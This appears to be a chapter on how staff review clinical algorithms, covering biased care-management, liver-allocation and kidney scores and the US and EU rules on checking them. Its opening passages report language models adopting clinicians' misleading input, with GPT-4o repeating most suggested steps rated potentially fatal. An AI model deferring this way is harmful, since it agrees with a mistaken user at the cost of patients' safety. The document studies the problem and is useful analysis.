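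Expert input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and misleading input lowered it by 5.4 points. If these averages held in practice, sharing an opinion would improve the model's list whenever the clinician's own list was right more than about 21% of the time. But a clinician who already has the correct diagnosis gains little from seeing the model repeat it, and Lopez and colleagues can't tell whether the model copied the expert input or reasoned better because of it. Misleading input harms the clinicians who have missed the diagnosis and most need a second opinion.

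Misleading input lowered GPT-4o's score by 29.8 points and had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Pro's. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the suggested steps that expert raters thought could kill the patient, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced the average repetition rate for these potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%.

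The clinicians' lists contained opinions about diagnosis and treatment, not corrections to a demographic assumption, so the study doesn't directly test what happens when a doctor mentions weight training. It still gives doctors a reason to tell the model the fact without the conclusion. "She has lifted weights for twenty years" gives the model new information, whereas "her kidneys are probably fine" encourages it to agree. If it then agrees, that isn't independent confirmation, just as a second creatinine equation can't confirm the first. A doctor who asks the model before sharing an opinion at least gets a separate answer.

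Lopez and colleagues also tried telling the model that the clinician was unsure. In three recent models, this recovered the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. Clinicians who are confidently wrong have no reason to add this warning, so the software would have to add it to every case.

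## Deployed tools: what review by staff caught and missed

A clinician who gets an odd answer from a language model can ask again. When a hospital builds a score into its routine, staff usually see one number per patient, and the routine limits what they can do about it. Three such tools have a long public record: an American score used to select patients for extra care, the British score used to match livers to patients, and the race coefficient in the equation used to estimate kidney function. Each put one group of patients at a disadvantage for years, even though doctors were involved in each decision.

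### A score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care-management programmes for patients with complex illnesses, who get dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial scores to decide whom to consider. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had unusually complete access to one of these scores at a large academic hospital. They could see what went into it and what it predicted, and they had the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The process worked like this:

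1. Software collects a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race.
2. A model uses these to predict the patient's total medical costs for the current year. This prediction is the risk score.
3. If the score is above the 97th percentile, the software automatically identifies the patient for enrolment.
4. If the score is above the 55th percentile, the patient's primary care doctor gets information from the records and considers whether the programme would help.

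The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, and using this score meant assuming that they were also the patients who would cost the most. This target premise failed for Black patients, who cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor even when insured, and that mistrust and doctors' own biases may also play a part. An accurate prediction of cost therefore tends to rank a Black patient below an equally ill white patient, even though race isn't an input.

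At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. A count of conditions misses undiagnosed illnesses, but measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function also showed that Black patients were sicker.

An ordinary calibration check would not have found the problem. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059, so the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. A reviewer can find a wrong coefficient by splitting results by group, but must also compare the score with a different outcome to find a wrong target.

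### What the doctors' review changed

A doctor didn't need to know any of this to correct the score for a patient above the 55th percentile. The doctor could read the file, see that the patient was very ill, and recommend enrolment. To find out how far this happened, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled, about 1.3% of the sample, with groups of the same size chosen in other ways:

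| How patients are chosen | Share who are Black | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Worst predicted health, whatever the score | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The share of Black patients among those chosen was 0.9 percentage points higher than if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing by predicted health alone would have raised the share by 10.9 points. By this measure, review closed about 8% of the gap. The 0.9-point difference could easily be due to chance, so review may not have closed the gap at all.

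The last column is more discouraging because it suggests the problem went beyond race. The enrolled patients had no more chronic illness than a random selection of patients with the same scores. If doctors had used the files to pick out their sickest patients, the figure should have been well above 3.4%.

The doctors' judgement only partly explains these figures. Enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether they had continuous insurance. The software automatically identified about 3% of the sample, more than twice as many patients as enrolled, so most of those it identified never joined the programme. Doctors may also have looked for the patients who would benefit most, who aren't always the sickest.

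A simulation shows that review had a lot of room to help. Picking the patients in the worst predicted health at each score level, without changing how many enrol at that level, achieves about four-fifths of what choosing by health alone would. But the simulation used a model to rank patients across the whole health system. A doctor with three referred patients can't tell whether they are sicker than hundreds of others with similar scores.

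Changing the target was more effective. The researchers trained three models in the same way, all without race, and compared the patients who scored above the 97th percentile. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model is less useful to a health system that mainly wants to control spending, since the patients it picked accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

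The paper's best-known figure comes from a simulation that removes bias, in which the Black share of automatically identified patients rises from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaces healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, using the illnesses that patients turned out to have. A real model would have to predict those illnesses, so 26.7% is probably closer to what a new prediction target could achieve.

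The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new version whose target combined health with cost. In a test on stored data, this version reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The company had not yet put it into use when the paper appeared.

### A score that named the patient

British liver surgeons have less freedom than the American doctors, who could enrol a patient whom the software had only referred. Allen, Taylor and colleagues write that before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre then chose among its own patients by estimated need.

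Since March 2018, the UK has ranked most adults waiting for a liver transplant by a Transplant Benefit Score. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain the system in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* When a liver becomes available, software uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient to predict how long each patient would live with that liver and how long without a transplant. The score is the difference between the two, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer.

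The surgeon still decides whether the organ is suitable. But under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a centre can accept a named offer only for the named patient. A surgeon who thinks another patient on the same ward needs the liver more can refuse the offer but can't redirect it. Doctors can ask a national panel to let a patient with an unusual condition join the waiting list, but a successful appeal doesn't automatically give that patient priority.

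The national scheme uses the score to allocate only a minority of livers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 transplants between March 2018 and September 2025. Only 2,389 (36%) came from named offers to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, the groups that the score ranks. Some of the other livers went to emergency cases, children and people with rarer conditions, and 777 went through a fast-track scheme after they had been declined at every earlier stage. A further 1,699 came from donors who died after their hearts had stopped. These livers have a higher risk of failure, and the national scheme still offers them to a local centre, which can choose any patient on its list.

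### Why younger patients scored lower

The software counts survival only up to five years. A patient who would live 40 more years with a new liver gets no more credit than one who would live five.

In 2024, researchers in Edinburgh published a study of what this does to patients of different ages. They took data on 1,808 patients who had attended the Scottish transplant unit, added synthetic data where the score needed it, and calculated what the scheme would predict:

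| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UK scale) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Most patients of any age survive at least five years after a transplant, so both groups get nearly the maximum of about 1,826 days for survival with a new liver. Almost the whole difference in score therefore comes from predicted survival without one. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although its designers had justified it as also accounting for benefit.

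Suppose a 30-year-old would live 35 more years with a transplant and a 65-year-old would live 12 more. If their survival without one matches the medians in the table, the transplant would add about 33 years for the younger patient and 11 for the older. With the five-year limit, the gains become 2.6 years for the younger patient and 4.3 for the older, so the older patient gets the liver.

Giving the liver to the older patient may be right, because that patient is likely to die within months and the younger one may live long enough to get another offer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists two aims, to gain more years of life from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. These aims can conflict, and a score with a five-year limit serves the second much better than the first.

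The prediction of survival without a transplant may also be wrong. A patient who gets a liver leaves the waiting list, so nobody learns how long that patient would have lived without it. If doctors chose the sickest patients for transplants, data from those who stayed on the list will overstate how long patients in general would survive without one. The Edinburgh researchers warn that such biases could affect the scores. They also found that an older patient could score high enough to be likely to get an offer of a liver with disease too mild to meet the list's minimum criteria, while many younger patients would need very severe disease to score that high. The American and Eurotransplant systems they used for comparison did not prioritise patients by age.

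### How the liver problems came to light

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group told the planners that the five-year limit would underestimate the years of life that younger patients stood to gain, in comments quoted by Narayanan and colleagues. The planners had chosen five years because longer follow-up data weren't readily available. When the scheme started, PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced* told patients that age was one of the features the score used. Knowing this wouldn't have helped them much, because they would probably have expected a measure of benefit to favour the young.

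The *Financial Times* brought the issue to the wider public in November 2023 with the story of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. As Narayanan and colleagues retell it, she found out about the score by accident. Her liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of it, and she learned that they couldn't override it and that she couldn't appeal. She then used a web calculator built by a team under Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, to see how strongly age affected the result.

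This is the same check as running the kidney equation once with M and once with F. She could see how the score behaved without understanding the statistics behind it, and her doctors could have done it too. But a doctor who found that a patient would score much higher at 65 could not have used that finding to get the patient a liver through the named-offer system.

The newspaper quoted a liver specialist as saying that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 through other routes. The specialist's claim was therefore exaggerated, but these figures don't show whether younger patients got as many livers as they should have.

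The same score contained another error, which staff did notice. It predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise similar patients without cancer. The developers had built separate models for the two groups from different data sources, so the mistake wasn't obvious from either model's coefficients. In the score's first three years, not counting a pause during the pandemic, cancer patients rarely received livers through it.

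A committee that monitored the scheme became concerned about how few offers these patients were getting, a pattern no surgeon could have seen in one patient's score. NHS Blood and Transplant records that its liver advisers agreed in November 2019 to review the matter. The correction took until October 2022. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) called for more transparency about how the score works.

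Counting offers was enough to reveal the cancer problem, but the age problem is harder to find this way. A committee that mainly tracks deaths on the waiting list is tracking the outcome the score handles best. A younger patient who waits two years in poor health and then gets a liver counts as a success, and nobody counts the years of life lost decades later. According to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*, younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, includes an account from someone who waited more than three years and became too ill to work.

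### Did the liver score save lives?

The main argument for the score is that fewer patients die waiting. The Edinburgh paper accepts that short-term deaths on the list fell after 2018 and death rates became similar across age groups. Narayanan and colleagues also accept that the new system saves more lives than the old one. They suspect the reason may be better prediction of who will die soon, or simply the move from regional to national sharing, which happened at the same time.

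The official monitoring figures are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adult patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the annual figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Within two years of joining, the figure was 12% to 14% before the scheme and 9% to 14% after. Some years were clearly better than any before 2018, but there has been no steady fall, and the pandemic disrupted several of the years since. These ranges make it hard to estimate how many lives the score itself has saved.

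A committee has since reviewed the whole scheme for NHS Blood and Transplant. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 response to the committee's draft report, outlines its recommendations. The committee recommended that age not enter the new scheme as an unadjusted variable, that patients be able to appeal against their priority, and that there be a tool for calculating scores. It also favoured a system based on need that takes account of quality of life and other clinical factors. PSC Support, which represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood, welcomed most of the recommendations.

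It also called on the scheme to let centres keep choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, at least until the new system has proved fair. The score didn't allocate these livers, and clinicians had used them to help some patients whom it disadvantaged. This is the clearest sign that doctors were correcting for the score.

Manas (2025) announced in the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026 that the committee had completed its review and that the work was moving to implementation. He named two people to lead it, including Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 letter. Implementation may take a while. PSC Support complained that some changes agreed earlier had still not happened after more than five years.

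### A coefficient printed on the report

Of the three tools, the kidney equation gave reviewers the most information and the most power to override an estimate. Staff could see that it adjusted for race because, for years, many American laboratories printed two estimates on the same report, one for African American patients and one for everyone else. Kidney doctors could also read the race coefficient in the published formula, and the transplant rules let them replace an estimate with a measured creatinine clearance.

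Some hospitals dropped the coefficient on their own, but national practice changed only after the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force in 2020. In 2021 the task force recommended that all laboratories adopt the refitted equation without race. OPTN banned race-based estimates from its waiting-time rules in 2022, and from January 2023 it required transplant programmes to look for Black patients whom the old estimates had delayed. If a programme could document that a patient would have qualified earlier without the coefficient, it could apply for an earlier start date for the patient's waiting time.

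By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 Black patients had received a correction averaging about two years, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, which ran the system under contract. A gap of a few points in an estimate can delay a patient this long because kidneys often fail slowly. With the coefficient, the 2009 equation's result did not fall to 20 until the same calculation without it had fallen to 17.3. If a patient's estimate without the coefficient falls by 1.5 points a year, the drop from 20 to 17.3 takes about 22 months.

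Programmes found these patients by recalculating from old creatinine results with one multiplication left out, without examining anyone again or learning anything new about them. The patients' own doctors could have done the same at the time, but few delays came to light earlier.

One reason is that the coefficient was the accepted standard. A doctor who ignored it for every Black patient would have been changing the equation, which is a bigger step than overriding one result. Another reason is that one patient's measured filtration rate is only weak evidence about a coefficient. A doctor could have corrected that patient's waiting time without settling whether the coefficient was right, but only by ordering a measurement that most patients never had.

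Some of the 14,300 patients probably had a true filtration rate above 20 on their corrected start dates. In the data that Inker and colleagues used to check the equations, dropping the race coefficient from the 2009 equation made estimates for Black participants too low. The corrections give Black patients the waiting time they would have had if their race had been left blank, which is a reasonable remedy for a rule that treated people with identical blood results differently. Patients with no blood tests from the relevant years would have had more trouble proving a delay, and those with poor access to care are the most likely to lack such tests.

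The three tools gave staff quite different opportunities to intervene:

| | Care-management score | Liver score | Kidney equation with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff could see | The referred patient's records | The patient named in the offer | Often both estimates |
| What they needed to know to find the error | How ill other patients with the same score were | That survival counted only up to five years | The average error in many Black patients |
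| What they could change | Whether to recommend a referred patient | Whether to accept the liver for that patient | Whether to measure one patient's clearance |
| What exposed the problem | Researchers with the full data | Patient groups, a web calculator and outside researchers | Published criticism and a national task force |

Giving reviewers more power would have helped most with the liver score, because a doctor who understood the problem could do little about it. It might have helped much less with the kidney equation, since doctors could already work around the estimate. Employers can also restrict what reviewers do in practice, as patients have alleged in lawsuits over insurers' predictions of length of stay.

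### Do staff know which variables their tools use?

There is little direct evidence on this question. Clinicians are most likely to know about a variable if they have to enter it themselves, as with the birth calculator. Some of the clinicians Rubashkin and colleagues interviewed knew about its race field and entered every patient as white.

Clinicians may know that a tool uses a variable and still disagree with using it. In the New York survey by Cron and colleagues, far more clinicians used a birth calculator than believed that race or ethnicity contributes to success. Some of them may have been using the revised calculator, which leaves race out. Others may have relied on a score whose premise they rejected, perhaps because they didn't know it included race or because their practice expected them to use it. These two survey answers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. In a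 better survey, researchers would show clinicians the tool they use, then ask them to list its inputs and say which way each one moves the result.

The liver score suggests that even specialists would find the last part difficult. Age was on the public list of inputs, but Meredith's doctors reportedly knew little about the score. Her account covers only one patient's doctors, so it can't show how common this is. The seven patient groups also complained in 2025 that the weight of each variable was still unclear. Software usually takes age and sex straight from the record, which gives busy staff little reason to think about either.

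Hospitals can partly make up for this by testing their tools on their own patients. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 technology survey, 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models, most of them from the company that supplied their record system. Of the hospitals with such models, 61% said they had tested them for accuracy on local data and 44% said they had tested them for bias. These answers are self-reported, and tests for bias can vary widely. A hospital that compared predicted with actual costs for Black and white patients could truthfully have reported testing for bias and still missed the error that Obermeyer's team found.

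## Law: duties to check, show and individualise

A hospital may test its tools for bias voluntarily or because the law requires it. American and European rules now cover several things a care team needs in order to check a model, such as knowledge of its inputs and the authority to reject its advice. Some of these rules bind hospitals and others bind software developers or insurers, but few directly help a doctor who is deciding about one patient.

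### Hospitals must look for demographic variables

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform law of 2010, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces it. HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), the rule that implements the law, has a section on decision tools, 45 CFR 92.210. The section, which AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces, sets three duties for hospitals and other recipients of federal money:

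- They must not discriminate through their use of decision tools.
- They must make reasonable efforts, on an ongoing basis, to identify tools with inputs that measure any of the six characteristics.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

HHS first proposed a rule about "clinical algorithms" but changed the term to "patient care decision support tools", which includes paper flowcharts as well as software. According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, the term covers tools that recommend care or determine eligibility, but not those for scheduling, staffing or automated medical coding.

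The 2021 kidney equation uses age and sex, so a hospital has to identify it but doesn't have to stop using it. The National Law Review notes that HHS prescribed no specific steps for reducing risk, and McDermott adds that HHS set no schedule for reassessing tools. A hospital might reasonably warn staff that the sex entry can mislead for transgender patients and make cystatin C easy to order. Another might do much less and still argue that its efforts were reasonable.

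The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so it can miss some of the errors that matter most. The care-management score that Obermeyer's team studied used age and sex but not race. A hospital would have had to identify the score, but a review of how it used age and sex would not have found that it disadvantaged Black patients. If a tool used only insurance status and past costs, the hospital wouldn't have to identify it, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

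HHS confirmed in a letter that the duties extend to artificial intelligence that uses race, sex or the other characteristics as inputs. But a language model that reads free text has no race field. It is unclear whether the word "Black" in a patient's notes counts as an input variable, so a cautious hospital would assume that it does.

In October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi struck down several provisions of the 2024 rule to the extent that they treated discrimination by gender identity as sex discrimination. In a June 2026 Federal Register notice, HHS listed these provisions, which don't include section 92.210, and confirmed that the rest of the rule remains in force. In a press release the same day, HHS said it would continue to enforce the protections for race, colour, national origin, age and disability, and the sex discrimination protections that the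 court's order left intact.

A hospital still has to identify the kidney equation because it uses sex. But if a transgender man's place in the transplant queue depends on whether his record has an M or an F, HHS probably won't treat his complaint as gender-identity discrimination. He could still argue that the hospital discriminated by sex in some other way, but that may be harder to prove.

The duty works best for errors that only a review of many patients can find, because it falls on an organisation that holds their records. A doctor learns nothing new from it about the patient in the room unless the hospital passes on what it found.

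### Developers will no longer have to disclose what is in a tool

Since January 2025, another federal rule has required developers of certified health-record software to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so the rule affects most of them. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions*, guidance from the federal office that runs the certification scheme, says the rule applies even if another company built the tool.

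Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists some of these facts: the tool's intended use, the patients it is meant for, its known risks, its training data and inputs, and how outsiders validated it. A team needs much the same facts to check a coverage premise or a target premise.

This requirement ends on 28 December 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule known as HTI-5, is meant to reduce the burden on software developers. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the scheme's 60 criteria, according to Healthcare Dive. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it removed only 14 and revised seven. But it still abolished the source attributes, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

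Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the office's reasons, which were that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion.

The point about clinicians is plausible, because a doctor with a full waiting room is unlikely to read 31 facts about a sepsis alert, and in the experiments described earlier, showing people the basis of a model's advice didn't reliably help them catch its errors. But a large majority of the public comments opposed the change, and some argued that the main readers were the hospital committees that buy tools and monitor their safety. The experiments tested individual decisions, so they don't show whether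 the information helps a committee that has weeks to compare products.

Relying on the nondiscrimination rule here is also odd. That rule requires hospitals to find out which tools use demographic variables, and one way to do this is to ask the developer, but HTI-5 removes the developer's duty to answer. If a developer refuses, the hospital may be able to show that it made a reasonable effort, even though it learned nothing.

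Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers model clauses, a checklist to use before buying a tool, and criteria for deciding whether the tool should keep race as a variable. Runquist also proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve poor patients. They probably need it most, since a small rural hospital often can't threaten to buy from another vendor the way a large hospital group can.

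### The FDA asks whether a clinician could check

The FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt if it meets four criteria. The last is that the developer intends clinicians to be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations" (quoted in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026), so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

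This criterion nearly writes Albert and Delano's argument into law, because it treats software as less risky if a clinician can check it. But it doesn't require anyone to check. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that it helps decide whether the FDA regulates the software as a device. Developers who want the exemption have a reason to explain their tools, but those who don't explain them can still sell them by meeting the FDA's requirements for devices.

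According to Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet the criterion by stating the software's intended use, patient population and required inputs, and by describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. This information overlaps with the source attributes that HTI-5 abolishes. However, the recommendation is in a guidance document, which sets out how the FDA interprets the law and doesn't bind developers as the law itself does.

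The kidney equation easily meets the criterion. But even an excellent description of a language model's training wouldn't show how the word "Black" affected one patient's urgency rating. The model's own explanation may not mention race either, as Wang, Wang and Yang found in their triage audit.

The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reports that the new version more clearly allows exempt software to give a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The trials of direct advice covered earlier had mixed results, so it's hard to predict whether this change will help.

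Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now treats time-critical decisions as a reason why a clinician may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation independently. It used to discuss them under a different criterion. The change is realistic, because nobody treating an emergency like Sam's can stop to study an algorithm. But the FDA hasn't defined "time-critical", and many decisions that aren't emergencies take place in ten-minute appointments. Where the FDA does find that there is too little time, it regulates the software, which doesn't give the clinician more time.

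### Europe requires people who can say no

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act goes further than the American rules, because it covers what the person overseeing a system must be able to do. It applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes most AI in medical devices that need outside certification, as well as systems for emergency triage. Developers have to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can:

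- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for signs that it is going wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it

Article 26 also requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

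Article 14 is the only rule covered here that mentions automation bias by name. Awareness of the bias may not achieve much by itself, since planted errors misled the doctors in the Lahore trial despite their training. The right to override is more concrete. The liver surgeons could refuse an organ but could not offer it to a different patient on the ward, so they had no real power to reverse an allocation based on the score. If a similar system came under Article 14, its designers would have to explain how anyone could reverse its output.

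Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set a date of August 2027 for them, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest. For triage systems, the Act set a date of August 2026, and the Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest.

The Act also covers fewer kinds of model than the American nondiscrimination rule. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and it isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. It probably wouldn't cover a published equation for estimating kidney function, even one with a race coefficient.

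### Insurers must consider the individual

Insurers also use predictions about patients, often to decide whether to pay for treatment a care team has recommended. Here American law comes closest to requiring what Binns calls individual justice.

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits, mostly to people over 65. Since January 2024, federal rules (42 CFR 422.101) have required these plans to judge whether care is medically necessary from the patient's own medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare said that a plan may use an algorithm to help make a decision, but not one that decides from a larger dataset instead of the patient's own circumstances. For example, a plan can't use a predicted length of stay as its only reason to stop paying for a nursing home.

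California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, sets similar limits for state-regulated health insurers. If an insurer uses AI or another algorithm to review requests for care, the tool must take account of the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, and must not base its decision "solely on a group dataset". Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional can refuse care as medically unnecessary.

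The word "solely" is needed because a ban on all use of group data would be unworkable. Even a doctor who expects a broken hip to heal in a certain time is relying on other patients. But a cursory review can be enough to satisfy the word. Suppose a model predicts a stay of 17 days, and a reviewer opens the patient's file, sees nothing that stands out and approves 17 days. The decision no longer rests solely on group data, although the file may not have influenced it. An outsider would struggle to distinguish this from a careful review that reached the same answer.

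SB 1120 generally doesn't protect people in Medicare Advantage plans, because federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans. The best-known dispute over predicted lengths of stay involves these plans.

### The dispute over nH Predict

nH Predict is a tool from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group acquired in 2020. It compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long that person will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They allege that the company used these predictions to cut off payment for care that patients still needed.

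According to the lawsuit, which draws on reporting by the news outlet STAT, the company's managers told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't. For a 17-day prediction, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, employees had practically no discretion. If it applied to an average over many patients, an employee who let one person stay longer would have had to send someone else home sooner. Either way, a reviewer could know that a patient was an exception and still have a strong reason to follow the prediction.

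UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

The plaintiffs also allege that the tool is wrong about 90% of the time, because more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned. But the overturn rate for appeals doesn't establish the error rate for all denials, since the plaintiffs estimate that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, or 20 in every 10,000. If 18 of the 20 win, we learn that those 18 denials were wrong, but very little about the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. It could also be high enough to harm many people who were too ill to appeal.

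In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. It allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith. The plan documents stated that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, so the plaintiffs can argue that UnitedHealth broke its promise to patients if an algorithm made those decisions instead. The court has not found that UnitedHealth put pressure on its staff or that nH Predict decided anyone's care, because at this stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether the law would then give them a remedy.

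A federal pilot called WISeR provides better evidence of what human reviewers do with an insurer's algorithm. In 2026, traditional Medicare began using AI companies to screen requests for certain treatments in six states. Nonalgorithmic reports on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised approvals to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

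These reviewers clearly did more than repeat the AI's conclusions. But the figures don't show that the AI was wrong in those 22 cases, because it may have been designed to refer any doubtful request to a reviewer. They also don't show whether the reviewers' decisions were correct. The companies earn part of their fee from the savings on denied requests, which gives them a reason to deny too many. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

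### What a reviewer gets from each rule

The rules differ in what they give the person who has to check a model:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Information for the reviewer | Authority for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nondiscrimination rule (92.210) | Hospitals and others with federal money | Whatever the hospital finds and passes on | None |
| Source attributes | Developers of certified record software | Inputs, training data and validation, until 28 December 2026 | None |
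| FDA exemption | Developers who want to avoid device regulation | The basis of the recommendation | None, though it assumes the clinician decides |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Developers and users of high-risk AI | The system's limits and how to interpret it | Power to disregard or reverse the output |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Private Medicare plans | The patient's own history and notes | Room to depart from a prediction |
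| SB 1120 | Insurers that California regulates | The patient's own history and circumstances | Only a clinician can refuse care as unnecessary |

None of these rules guarantees a minimum amount of time for each patient. The FDA considers lack of time only when it classifies software. The EU Act's duty to support the people responsible for oversight might include giving them enough time, but the Act sets no amount. The rules also don't protect clinicians from being sued over an override that turns out badly.

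### The legal risk of disagreeing with AI

Doctors have some reason to worry about this. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. People acting as jurors read about a radiologist who had looked at a CT scan and missed either a brain bleed that left the patient with permanent brain damage or a lung cancer that killed the patient. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI system had flagged the problem or also missed it.

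When the AI had flagged the brain bleed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient against the radiologist, compared with about 50% when the AI had also missed it. For the lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and about 64%. The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the difference came from the AI's advice. Fewer participants sided with the patient if they learned how often the AI was wrong.

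In every version, the radiologist was wrong and the patient came to serious harm, so the experiments measure only the legal risk of a mistaken override. A radiologist who correctly rejects a false alarm is unlikely to be sued, because the patient is fine. The participants also read a short summary, while real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case before they vote. Bettelheim notes that this area has few legal precedents.

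Even so, the risk could change how doctors behave. Under the condition for helpful overrides, a doctor should override when the chance of being right exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*), where *B* is the benefit of a correct override and *C* the cost of a mistaken one. If a mistaken override also brings a personal loss *L* from the risk of being sued, a doctor who takes this into account will override only when the chance exceeds:

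$$\frac{C+L}{B+C+L}$$

If *B*, *C* and *L* are all equal, the threshold rises from one half to two-thirds. A doctor who is 60% sure the model is wrong about a patient would then follow the model, even though overriding it would be better for the patient on average.

This deterrent might help some patients by preventing mistakes, since people who can override a formula tend to do it too often. But the legal risk in these experiments comes from doing less than the AI advised. A doctor who orders a cystatin C test despite a reassuring kidney estimate is doing more, so probably faces little legal risk. Doctors will probably order extra tests whenever an AI system raises an alarm, which Bernstein calls a concern because of the cost and the anxiety for patients. Some of these tests would usefully check a doubtful assumption, but others would protect only the doctor.

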